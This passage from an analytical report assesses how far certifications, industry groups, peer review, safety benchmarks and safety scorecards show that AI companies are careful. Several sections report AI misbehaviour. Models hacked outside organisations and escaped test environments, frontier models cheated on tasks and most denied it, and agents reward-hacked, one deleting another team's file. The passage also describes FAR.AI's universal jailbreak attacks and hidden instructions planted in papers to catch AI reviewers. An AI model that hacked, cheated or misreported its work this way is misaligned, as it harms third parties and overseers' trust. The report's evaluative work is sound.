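| INPO | Visiting inspectors, about every two years | Cheaper insurance, standing among peers and sometimes executives' jobs | Great improvement, but no comparison group |

Outside checks seem to help, but TRUSTe shows they aren't enough when the checker is lenient. ISO 14001 and INPO also operated alongside government regulators that did their own inspections and could punish violations. King and Lenox suggested that a scheme needs sanctions from "informed outsiders", meaning people who can investigate a company properly and have no stake in protecting it.

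AI companies now have some outside checks, including METR's work at Anthropic and the audits promised under the White House accord. But no government inspector works inside a frontier developer with the power to shut down its training runs, and California's fines are small. There is also no mutual insurer that charges a developer more after a bad inspection. One could be set up, but it would struggle to set premiums because it would have hardly any past accidents to base them on.

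An accident at one AI company somewhat harms the others. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Public Citizen and its allies sued OpenAI's competitors as well, and a catastrophe at any developer would probably bring strict laws for all of them. But a scandal at one company may also help another, because worried customers can easily switch from ChatGPT to Claude. Most nuclear operators in 1979 were local monopolies that didn't compete for customers, so they could lend inspectors to each other's plants without revealing much that would hurt their business. Anthropic, by contrast, redacted METR's findings because other developers might have learned from them.

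A shared reputation also gives companies a weaker reason to fix a problem than a shared danger does. King and Lenox note that a fishing community that overfishes runs out of fish, but a trade association worried about its industry's image can try to change public opinion instead of fixing the problem. An AI industry group could do the same by publishing reassuring material and lobbying, and its members would get much of the benefit they wanted.

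### What ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 examine

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the AI counterpart of ISO 14001. It covers an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation develops or uses AI. The organisation has to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, on matters such as data quality and how concerns are reported. An organisation can leave out a control if it explains why.

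The organisation chooses and pays an outside certifier, which examines its records and interviews staff. Certificates normally last three years, with a shorter audit each year. The certifier doesn't test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or whether it tries to deceive its users. The standard sets no limit on acceptable risk, so a company could assess a dangerous model, decide under its own procedure to accept the danger, and keep its certificate. Each certificate has a stated scope, which may cover only some of a company's products.

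Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had earned an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The escapes from cybersecurity tests that it disclosed in 2026 show how little a customer could have inferred from the certificate about whether Anthropic's tests were properly sealed off. The certifier may still have done its job well, because even a company with good procedures can make a serious mistake, and the standard expects companies to find mistakes and correct them.

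A SOC 2 report covers even less of what people usually mean by AI safety. An accounting firm examines a company's controls over its information systems, using criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. For a Type 1 report, the firm assesses whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, it also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year.

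A bank that wants to send customer records to an AI company has good reason to ask for a Type 2 report. It should read the report as well as check that one exists, because the accountants list the tests they ran and any controls that failed. The report may also be useful evidence about how well the company protects a model from theft, if it covers the systems that store the model. It provides almost no evidence about how the model will behave in use.

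Nobody appears to have measured selection or treatment effects for either scheme among AI companies. The research on ISO 14001 is the best guide to ISO/IEC 42001, since both standards require a management system and rely on yearly outside audits. It suggests that certification could help AI companies avoid careless breaches of clear rules, such as missing California's deadline for reporting a safety incident. Certification seems less likely to help with questions that no law settles, such as how much danger is acceptable in a new model.

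It is harder to predict which companies will seek certification. A certificate costs a large developer little relative to its revenue, and big customers increasingly expect one, so careful developers are probably not much more likely than careless ones to hold one (a likelihood ratio not far above 1). The ratio would be higher if certifiers published how many applicants they refused and which certificates they withdrew, because customers could then see whether a careless company was likely to fail.

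### Joining the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that develops and shares safety practices, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2024, the Forum's *Membership* page listed three criteria: the ability to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, a track record of safety, and willingness to contribute to the Forum's work. Under the second criterion, a company had to publicly acknowledge the risks of frontier models, which is weak evidence of safety work because a company can easily do so without acting on those risks.

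The capability requirement is much stricter. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as one that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least a year. A small laboratory with excellent safety work but a less capable model can't join, so membership is better evidence of a company's technical strength than of its caution. This selection could explain why Forum members scored higher on the 2023 White House commitments, since they had large policy and safety teams before the Forum existed.

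The Forum resembles INPO in one useful respect, which is that its members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. It announced the agreement in March 2025. A company that learns of a new jailbreak from a competitor can protect its own users sooner, so this sharing could make models safer even if the public never hears about it.

The Forum doesn't inspect its members as INPO does, and its published criteria don't require an outside audit. Some members have weakened their pledges to pause, and none is known to have lost its membership as a result. Expelling one would be awkward, since the members fund the Forum and it would lose much of its purpose without them. INPO has the same problem, but it can refer an uncooperative member to the insurer or the regulator.

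## Publication venues, peer review and researchers' credentials

Frontier developers publish research, and customers, recruits and officials often treat a safety paper at a leading conference as a sign of expertise. A paper is harder to get than a membership or a certificate, because it needs a new result and outside reviewers must accept it. The best-known venues are the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Computer scientists often rate a paper at one of them as highly as a journal paper.

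At these conferences, three or more volunteers usually review each paper without seeing the authors' names. The authors can reply, and a more senior researcher, the area chair, then recommends whether to accept it. An outsider who knows only that NeurIPS accepted a paper is relying on the judgement of a handful of people.

### Two committees judging the same papers

NeurIPS has twice tested how much that judgement depends on who the reviewers are. In 2014, the conference's chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale, without telling the reviewers that a second committee was judging the same paper (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023).

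| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected if both had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | About half | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

In 2021, a paper had a 49% chance of acceptance by one committee if the other had accepted it, and a 15% chance if the other had rejected it. Acceptance is therefore evidence of quality, but a reader shouldn't conclude much from a single paper's acceptance or rejection. The committees agreed about as often as in the earlier experiment, although submissions had grown more than fivefold.

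In 2021, selection for a talk or "spotlight" was barely more informative than acceptance alone. The two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for these honours and agreed on only three. They rejected outright 26 of each other's 54 choices, about the same rate as for accepted papers in general.

Much of the disagreement came from differences in taste. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after correcting for some reviewers being harsher than others, about half of the variation in scores reflected opinions peculiar to one reviewer. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked area chairs about the split decisions, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline. In other cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed. Those cases matter more to someone relying on a safety claim. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer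 Review*, cite an experiment at another large conference in which only one of 79 human reviews caught a flaw the experimenters had planted.

Cortes and Lawrence also checked how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers after seven years. Among 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations. Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, those with better scores were later cited more. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations measure influence rather than truth, but the result suggests that readers should treat publication in a respected venue as evidence that a paper isn't weak, not that it is among the best.

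The 2021 figures may slightly overstate the disagreement. Authors knew by then that they had two sets of reviews, and for 50 papers they responded only to the more favourable set.

### Reviewers who could see the names

Outsiders often judge a paper by its authors, and an experiment at a 2017 conference on web search and data mining suggests that expert reviewers do too. In *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) gave each of 500 papers to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and employers and two who couldn't. They estimated how much seeing this information changed the odds of a favourable review for papers that the blinded reviewers had rated equally good.

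A famous author multiplied a paper's odds of a favourable review by 1.63, a top university by 1.58, and a top company (Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook) by 2.10. A paper that would otherwise have a 25% chance of a favourable review, or odds of one to three, would have about a 35% chance with a famous author or a top university, and about a 41% chance with a top company. These estimates are rough, and the multiplier for companies could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.4.

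Reviewers at this conference also requested the papers they wanted to review, so those who could see names may have chosen papers for different reasons from those who couldn't. A later study, *The role of author identities in peer review*, cites published criticism of the experiment's design and methods. Other researchers have found similar favouritism, though not always in the same form. In *Equity and Fairness of Single- versus Double-Blind Review*, a field experiment with 530 submissions, reviewers who saw the names favoured senior co-authors, while those who didn't were slightly biased against women.

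The leading machine-learning conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, but this only partly protects researchers who compete with famous authors. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, an earlier version of Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin's (2017) paper, cites software that could identify who wrote an anonymous paper 40–50% of the time. Reviewers can often find the names by searching the web, since many researchers post their papers before the conference has decided whether to accept them.

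Researchers with a good record may well write better papers, so a name can be useful evidence of a paper's quality. But a good record is evidence of skill, and only weak evidence that an employer acts on the research. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, for example, even though two of the field's best-known researchers had led it. A large developer can also afford famous researchers more easily than a small one, regardless of which is more careful.

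### Too many papers, and reviews written by AI

Conferences now need far more reviewers than they did in 2021. NeurIPS's submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, and ICML's rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. The NeurIPS program chairs wrote in *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) that growth on this scale makes reviewing noisier, partly because less experienced people have to do more of it. They also saw reviewers raise their scores just to end an argument with authors, then stay silent or critical in private. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) points out that unpaid graduate students and junior academics do much of the reviewing.

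*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) reports a detector's estimate that AI wrote 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 entirely and that people wrote 43% without its help. Such detectors make mistakes, so ICLR (2026) passed suspicious reviews to area chairs instead of punishing the reviewers automatically. It also rejected papers that cited nonexistent publications, after at least three people had looked at each case. That year someone scraped and released the identities of many authors and reviewers, and threats and attempts at collusion followed. The organisers reset the scores to their values before the authors replied and gave every paper a new area chair.

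Banning reviewers from using AI hardly affected acceptance rates in a randomised trial that Kim and colleagues ran with the organisers of ICML 2026. Of 16,877 papers whose authors had allowed reviewers limited help from AI, they switched a tenth to a policy that banned it. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others, and the average scores were almost identical.

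However, many reviewers ignored the ban. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under it admitted using AI, and the detector classed only about half of a sample of their reviews as human-written, compared with 37% under the looser policy. The trial therefore compared lower AI use with higher, and can't show what would happen with none. The organisers had also hidden instructions in the papers telling any AI system to include two randomly chosen phrases in its review. The phrases exposed 398 reviewers who had submitted their own papers to the conference, and ICML rejected 497 of those papers.

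A review written by AI may be better than one written by a tired volunteer. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews of 124 draft papers by university researchers with reviews by well-paid human experts. Former journal editors and a different company's AI model judged the reviews and preferred those written by AI. The AI reviews also made incorrect claims about a third as often. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that authors and reviewers in a 2026 pilot at AAAI, another large conference, preferred AI reviews on technical accuracy. They also said that the AI misread some equations and tables and had trouble telling serious problems from minor ones.

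But three reviews from the same model aren't independent, so passing them is a weaker test than passing three independent reviews. AI reviewing also introduces a new conflict of interest. A reviewer who asks Claude about a paper from Anthropic is consulting a product of the company under review, and the AAAI pilot ran on credits that OpenAI donated as a sponsor. Nobody has shown that models favour their makers' research, but conferences could avoid the possibility by using a model from a different company.

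### What a good score on a safety benchmark shows

Peer reviewers judge whether a paper is new and correct, but seldom whether it deserves to be called safety research. Many papers support that label with a better score on a safety benchmark. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) measured how closely scores on these benchmarks followed a model's general ability.

Ren and colleagues first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical knowledge. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to combine the 12 scores into one capability score, the weighted sum on which the models differed most. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. Identical rankings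 give a correlation of 100%, unrelated ones 0%, and exactly reversed ones −100%.

| Benchmark | What a safer score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising very capable models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
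| CrowS-Pairs | Showing less bias towards stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that draw out harmful answers | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving less ruthlessly in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Knowing less that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. TruthfulQA therefore correlated more strongly with capability than many capability tests did with each other, and a company could expect a better score on it just from training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. A benchmark with a low correlation may still measure nothing useful, but progress on it needs an explanation other than greater capability.

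Strong negative correlations are also informative. More capable models tended to be more sycophantic, so if a company's newest and strongest model is less sycophantic than its last one, that is better evidence of deliberate safety work than a higher TruthfulQA score.

The choice of measure can decide the result. Researchers who study how well a model estimates its chance of being right often use the Brier score, which had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models. The score rewards correct answers as well as good estimates. A measure that removed the reward for accuracy had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy.

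A paper can still be informative when its benchmark correlates highly with general capability. If researchers apply a new training method to one model and it then repeats fewer misconceptions, the improvement can't come from using a bigger model, although the method may have made the model more capable in general. Ren and colleagues agree that holding the model constant helps, but think researchers too easily drop the practice. They advise choosing benchmarks on which greater capability doesn't help. That would be too strict as a general rule, because a hospital has good reason to care about false answers even if the next model will give fewer of them.

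They also describe "safety by association", in which readers assume a paper is about safety because a safety team or a famous safety researcher wrote it. They argue that some of these papers would pass for ordinary work on making models more capable if they had a different introduction and a new list of authors. They add that researchers have a reason to encourage the mistake when a funder pays for safety.

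### Later tests of the benchmarks

The original results come from models of early 2024 and earlier, and researchers have since examined benchmarks for AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (July 2026), Wang, Han and colleagues ran four of these benchmarks on up to 22 models and found that the correlation between benchmark scores and general knowledge depended on how they scored the same answers. On R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell if records of an agent's actions are unsafe, scores from one method had a correlation of 0.71 with a standard knowledge test, while scores from another had a correlation of only 0.16. The second correlation had been 0.85 with nine models instead of 20, which shows that a correlation based on a few models can easily arise by chance.

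They also found that a program that always answers "unsafe" would score higher on R-Judge's main measure than five of the 21 real models, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. The benchmarks also ranked the models differently for safety. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, came first of 18 on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. On R-Judge it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the worst result of the 18. AgentHarm's score measures how much of a harmful task a model completes and ignores whether it refused, so a model can look safe because it lacks the ability to complete the task.

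Different benchmarks test different dangers, so they can disagree without any of them being bad. But a company with several scores to choose from can usually find one that makes its model look good. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds that safety depends on who uses a model and for what, since the knowledge that makes it a good chemistry tutor can also help someone do harm. *Safety Washing*, a paper at ICML 2026, broadens an older term to cover the tendency of current tests to make models look safer than they are in use.

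### Impact statements once everyone had to write one

In 2020 NeurIPS began to require a statement of each paper's broader impact, including possible harm to society. The conference's chairs wrote afterwards that about nine in ten submissions had one, and that most were roughly 100 words long. Authors had little reason to write more, because a frank account of possible harms could only give reviewers something to object to. Once nearly every submission had a statement, having one no longer distinguished thoughtful researchers from the rest.

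The following year, NeurIPS changed the format to a checklist covering reproducibility, research ethics and effects on society. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to questions such as whether they have discussed potential negative impacts. A checklist is easier to compare across papers than an essay, but also easier to complete without thinking. A critic of the X-Risk Sheet had feared the same about that form.

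Reviewers could send a paper to specialists in ethics, but they rarely agreed on which ones to send. In the 2021 experiment, two committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 and the other 22, but they had only three in common, when chance alone would have produced about one. A paper that went through without an ethics review may just have had reviewers who didn't think to ask for one.

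### What companies choose to publish

Conference reviewers see only what authors submit, and a company decides which of its results become papers. The effect of such choices is clearest in medicine, because American drug companies have to report their trials to the regulator even if they never publish them. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the regulator's records of 74 trials with the versions published in medical journals. The regulator considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, three were published as negative, 11 were published in a way that made them look positive, and 22 were not published. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the regulator considered only 51% of all the trials positive.

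No public register lists the safety experiments that AI companies have run, so nobody can compare them with the ones the companies published. A few news reports describe how companies control what their researchers publish. In December 2020, Reuters reported that Google had added an extra review for papers on sensitive topics and had told researchers on one paper to "take great care to strike a positive tone". Earlier that month, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, had left after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for staff to publish and could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months.

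Vox revealed in May 2024 that departing OpenAI employees had risked losing shares they had already earned if they didn't sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the condition within days and said it had never taken anyone's shares.

Companies sometimes have good reasons for secrecy, but outsiders usually can't tell these from a wish to hide bad news. A company's paper reporting a serious failure of its own model therefore deserves more weight than one reporting a success.

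Independent researchers could correct companies' accounts of their safety work, but many of them depend on the industry or on a few donors. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with an author from industry rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Much of the funding for AI safety research outside the companies comes from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. A funder can influence research without interfering, because researchers who need the next grant can guess which questions it would like them to ask.

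### Company blogs and public forums

Much safety research never goes to a conference. Anthropic, OpenAI and METR publish many of their findings on their own websites, and other researchers post on LessWrong and the related AI Alignment Forum. Speed is the main reason. Authors submitted full papers to ICML 2026 by January 28, learned the decisions on April 30 and met in July. By then, a company may have replaced the model they studied. A warning about a model that customers are using is more useful if it is published without waiting three months for review.

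Criticism on forums is also public. Under Scholl's *Safetywashing*, one commenter attacked the X-Risk Sheet by quoting a paper that the sheet's promoter had just posted, and someone who disclosed that he worked for the promoter replied. More than a year later, the site asked its readers to review the essay again, whereas conferences rarely check whether a paper has held up. One reviewer said he had used the word "safetywashing" at least every week or two, while another thought the essay did nothing to prepare people for how safetywashing would work in practice.

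Nobody has to check a forum post, and one can get hundreds of votes without any reader going through its calculations. Forum readers also tend to share the author's assumptions, and a young researcher may not want to criticise a possible employer in public. Conferences assign reviewers to every paper and keep them anonymous, so a graduate student can recommend rejecting a paper from Google without Google finding out. A company's own blog has neither protection unless the company invites critics and publishes what they write, as Anthropic has done with some of METR's reviews.

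A reader who can't judge the research can look for evidence that someone outside the company has tried to reproduce the result. Outsiders can do this when the researchers release their code and data and use a model that others can run. They usually can't reproduce a company's finding about its own unreleased model. This is true even if NeurIPS accepts the paper, because the reviewers can't run the model either.

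## Safety scorecards compared with measured safeguards

Several organisations grade AI companies on the policies, reports and papers they publish. People who rely on these grades can skip reading the documents, but they have to trust the grader's choice of what to count. Other researchers have begun to attack several companies' models under the same conditions and publish how well each model's safeguards hold. Comparing the grades with these results gives a rough check on whether companies with better grades also have better safeguards.

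### How the AI Safety Index arrives at a grade

The Future of Life Institute publishes the best-known scorecard, the AI Safety Index. Its Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute collected evidence until June 3, mostly from public documents, and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside reviewers, all volunteers, then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. The institute converted the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

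| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | B- | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | D | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D | C- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | D- |
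| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | D- | F |

Most of the indicators give companies credit for markers, such as publishing a safety framework, signing the European code of practice or answering the institute's survey. Only the current harms domain covers outcomes, and it makes up a sixth of the overall grade. Four of its nine indicators are benchmark results, so if reviewers weighted all nine equally, those results would determine about 7% of a company's grade.

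Reviewers choose their own weights, however. Suppose a company deserves a B (3.0) for its benchmark results and an F for its handling of serious incidents. A reviewer who gives the benchmarks 80% of the weight gets 2.4, a C+, while one who gives them 20% gets 0.6, an F. Their letters average to a D, which neither gave. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell when an average combines grades this far apart. The reviewers' comments do show one such difference. Some found little to evaluate in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there.

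Letter grades also make small differences look large. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 below the value of a C+, and one passage of the institute's report still lists its grade as a C+.

### Why the raters disagree

SaferAI scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, scored them at 5% and 20%. SaferAI scored only what companies had written in their safety frameworks, whereas AI Lab Watch tried to assess everything a company does to prevent an AI catastrophe, including its safety research. Meta can have a framework about as thorough as Google DeepMind's and still do far less other safety work. The Future of Life Institute's grades fit this explanation. Its reviewers put Meta only slightly behind Google DeepMind on frameworks, but a full grade behind on risk assessment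 and even further behind on information sharing.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on how much they disclose about their models, including the training data, the computing power and how people use them. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic scored 46 out of 100, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. DeepSeek scored 32 and Meta 31, although DeepSeek failed the AI Safety Index. IBM came first with 95, although it had missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a full safety framework. A company can be very open about a model with poor safeguards, so a high transparency score mainly means that outsiders can discover those weaknesses more easily.

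Agreement between scorecards can also be misleading, because they share material. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also supplied evidence, and in another domain it used AI Lab Watch's list of research papers.

### Who the raters are

The Future of Life Institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but it also campaigns on the subject it grades. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute itself, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. A developer that opposes such a ban loses credit on this indicator, however careful it is. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which sponsored California's SB 53, and another indicator concerns how companies engage with such laws. A campaign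 for stricter rules benefits when every company gets a poor grade. That might be a reason to discount how low the grades are, but it hardly explains why Anthropic scored higher than xAI.

Organisations that test models often have closer ties to the companies. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, reports in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions. It took no money directly from AI companies and had carried out no paid evaluations, but a harsh report on Anthropic could still put nearly a third of its income at risk. Transluce deserves credit for publishing these figures, which few outsiders would otherwise have known.

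Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that such ties are common among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organisations that promotes independent testing. For example, a METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce. The forum has a standard on conflicts of interest, but according to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman has little sympathy for many of these groups' aims, because he considers the idea that AI is about to destroy humanity a crank belief. But the omissions are weaknesses whatever one thinks of those aims, and leaving out pending job offers is probably the most serious.

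### Working to the score

The Future of Life Institute wants its index to create "reputational pressure", and SaferAI tells each company how it could raise its score on every criterion. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* cites research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Whether their responses improve safety depends on what the ratings reward.

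Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the 2026 index, and the institute credited it with a more detailed safety framework. Reviewers also found that Meta had retreated from its pledge to pause. They scored its whistleblowing policy reasonably well but marked it down because Meta was actively enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising the company. A scorecard based only on the policy's text would not have reflected this enforcement. A careless company can write a good whistleblowing policy in a few days, and more easily if the rater publishes detailed criteria.

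Companies can also tailor their models to a measured test, for instance by training them on its questions, so Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, keeps its benchmark questions private. But some measured tests are hard to pass without doing useful safety work. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, publishes a minimum standard for safeguards consisting only of defences that some developers already use. A developer that wanted only to meet the standard would still have to protect its models against the attacks the standard covers.

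### The cost of defeating four companies' safeguards

FAR.AI also comes closest to testing whether the markers correspond to measured results. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four companies' models, using several hundred thousand prompts in chemical, biological, cyber and related areas. FAR.AI then estimated how much an attacker with its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area.

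| Company and model tested | AI Safety Index | SaferAI | Transparency index | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | 2.66 | 34% | 46 | More than $14,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.28 | 33% | 35 | More than $14,000 |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.01 | 20% | 41 | Less than $300 |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | 0.65 | 16% | 14 | $58 across all areas; $24 for cyberattacks alone |

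FAR.AI describes a good result as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". It found no universal jailbreak for the first two models, so the true cost of one could be far above $14,000 for both and could differ widely between them. The estimates also assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold.

The AI Safety Index and SaferAI both rank the companies in the same order as the costs. This is encouraging, but a random ranking would match one time in twelve, because four companies can be ranked in 24 ways and two of those fit the costs, on which Anthropic and OpenAI are tied. The second match adds little, since the Future of Life Institute relied partly on SaferAI's work for its AI Safety Index. The transparency index doesn't match, because it ranks Google above OpenAI.

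The AI Safety Index matched the order of the companies better than the gaps between them. It puts Google just behind OpenAI and far ahead of xAI, but OpenAI's safeguards cost at least 46 times as much to defeat as Google's, and Google's cost at most about five times as much as xAI's. SaferAI's scores reflected these gaps better, with Google's 20% much closer to xAI's 16% than to OpenAI's 33%. That may be luck, but a plausible reason is that SaferAI assessed what each company had committed to do about severe risks, while Google earned some of its index grade for things like publishing information, which don't stop a jailbreak.

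The dates complicate the comparison. SaferAI scored frameworks from 2025, the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in early June 2026, and FAR.AI published its results at the end of July. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, about four months before Anthropic released Fable 5, so part of the difference between them may be due to Gemini being the older model.

Anthropic and OpenAI may also have had stronger reasons to protect these models. Fable 5 was the public successor to a system that could find and exploit software flaws without human guidance. According to the institute, the US Commerce Department cited national security when it ordered Fable 5's suspension within days of release, and it later placed similar restrictions on Sol. A company under such pressure might build strong safeguards even without a safety framework. But pressure in the summer of 2026 can't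 be the whole explanation, because FAR.AI says the best safeguards it tested took more than a year of steady investment.

The index itself includes some tests of how well models resist misuse, which could make the comparison partly circular. But leaving out the current harms domain and averaging the other five letter grades doesn't change the order of the four companies.

### The same question inside the index

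The index also allows a cruder comparison, across all nine companies, between grades for safety frameworks and grades for current harms. The correlation is about 0.7, where 1 means that the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. But nearly all of this correlation comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which did well on both. Among the other six, the correlation is close to zero. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no safety framework, yet they received better grades for current harms than Meta and xAI, which have both published one.

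This comparison is limited because the same panel graded both domains, and a reviewer who thought highly of a company's framework may have graded its harms more leniently. The current harms grades also include judgements about military contracts and lawsuits, as well as test results. Still, the figures suggest that a published framework helps to identify the three leaders, which most readers could already have named, but is little use for ranking the other companies.

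### What a jailbreak test leaves out

Misuse safeguards are only one part of safety. OpenAI and Anthropic did best in FAR.AI's tests, but *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (Chan, 2026) reports that in the same month both disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations during testing. Nobody had jailbroken those models. A safeguard that stops criminals from getting a model's help with a cyberattack may not stop the model from starting one by itself. The index couldn't take the incidents into account either, because the institute had stopped collecting evidence six weeks before July 16, when Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*).

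Cheating is another kind of failure that jailbreak tests don't cover. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave five frontier models cybersecurity tasks. It found that all five cheated and most didn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

A developer could also do well in FAR.AI's tests with a model that refused nearly everything, including help with a student's chemistry homework. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a newer index that tries to account for this by rewarding models that refuse harmful requests but still answer harmless ones.

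### The December tracker

On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker with 17 of its own benchmarks, which offers a second check on the grades. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent exploits a flaw in how a task is scored or reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a file that another team was using.

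The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Anthropic's best models in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Apart from OpenAI's lead over Anthropic, the companies rank in the same order in the AI Safety Index. The true rate for one of the Anthropic models at 4.1% could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, but this uncertainty is much too small to explain the gap between the leaders and xAI.

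Google also had the worst result. Its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, nearly eight times as often as Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Anthropic's models ranged from 4.1% to 14.1%, with Claude Opus 5 the highest. The AI Safety Index gives each company a single grade, so it doesn't show these differences between models. A bank choosing between two Google models would learn more from the tracker, as long as it covers both.

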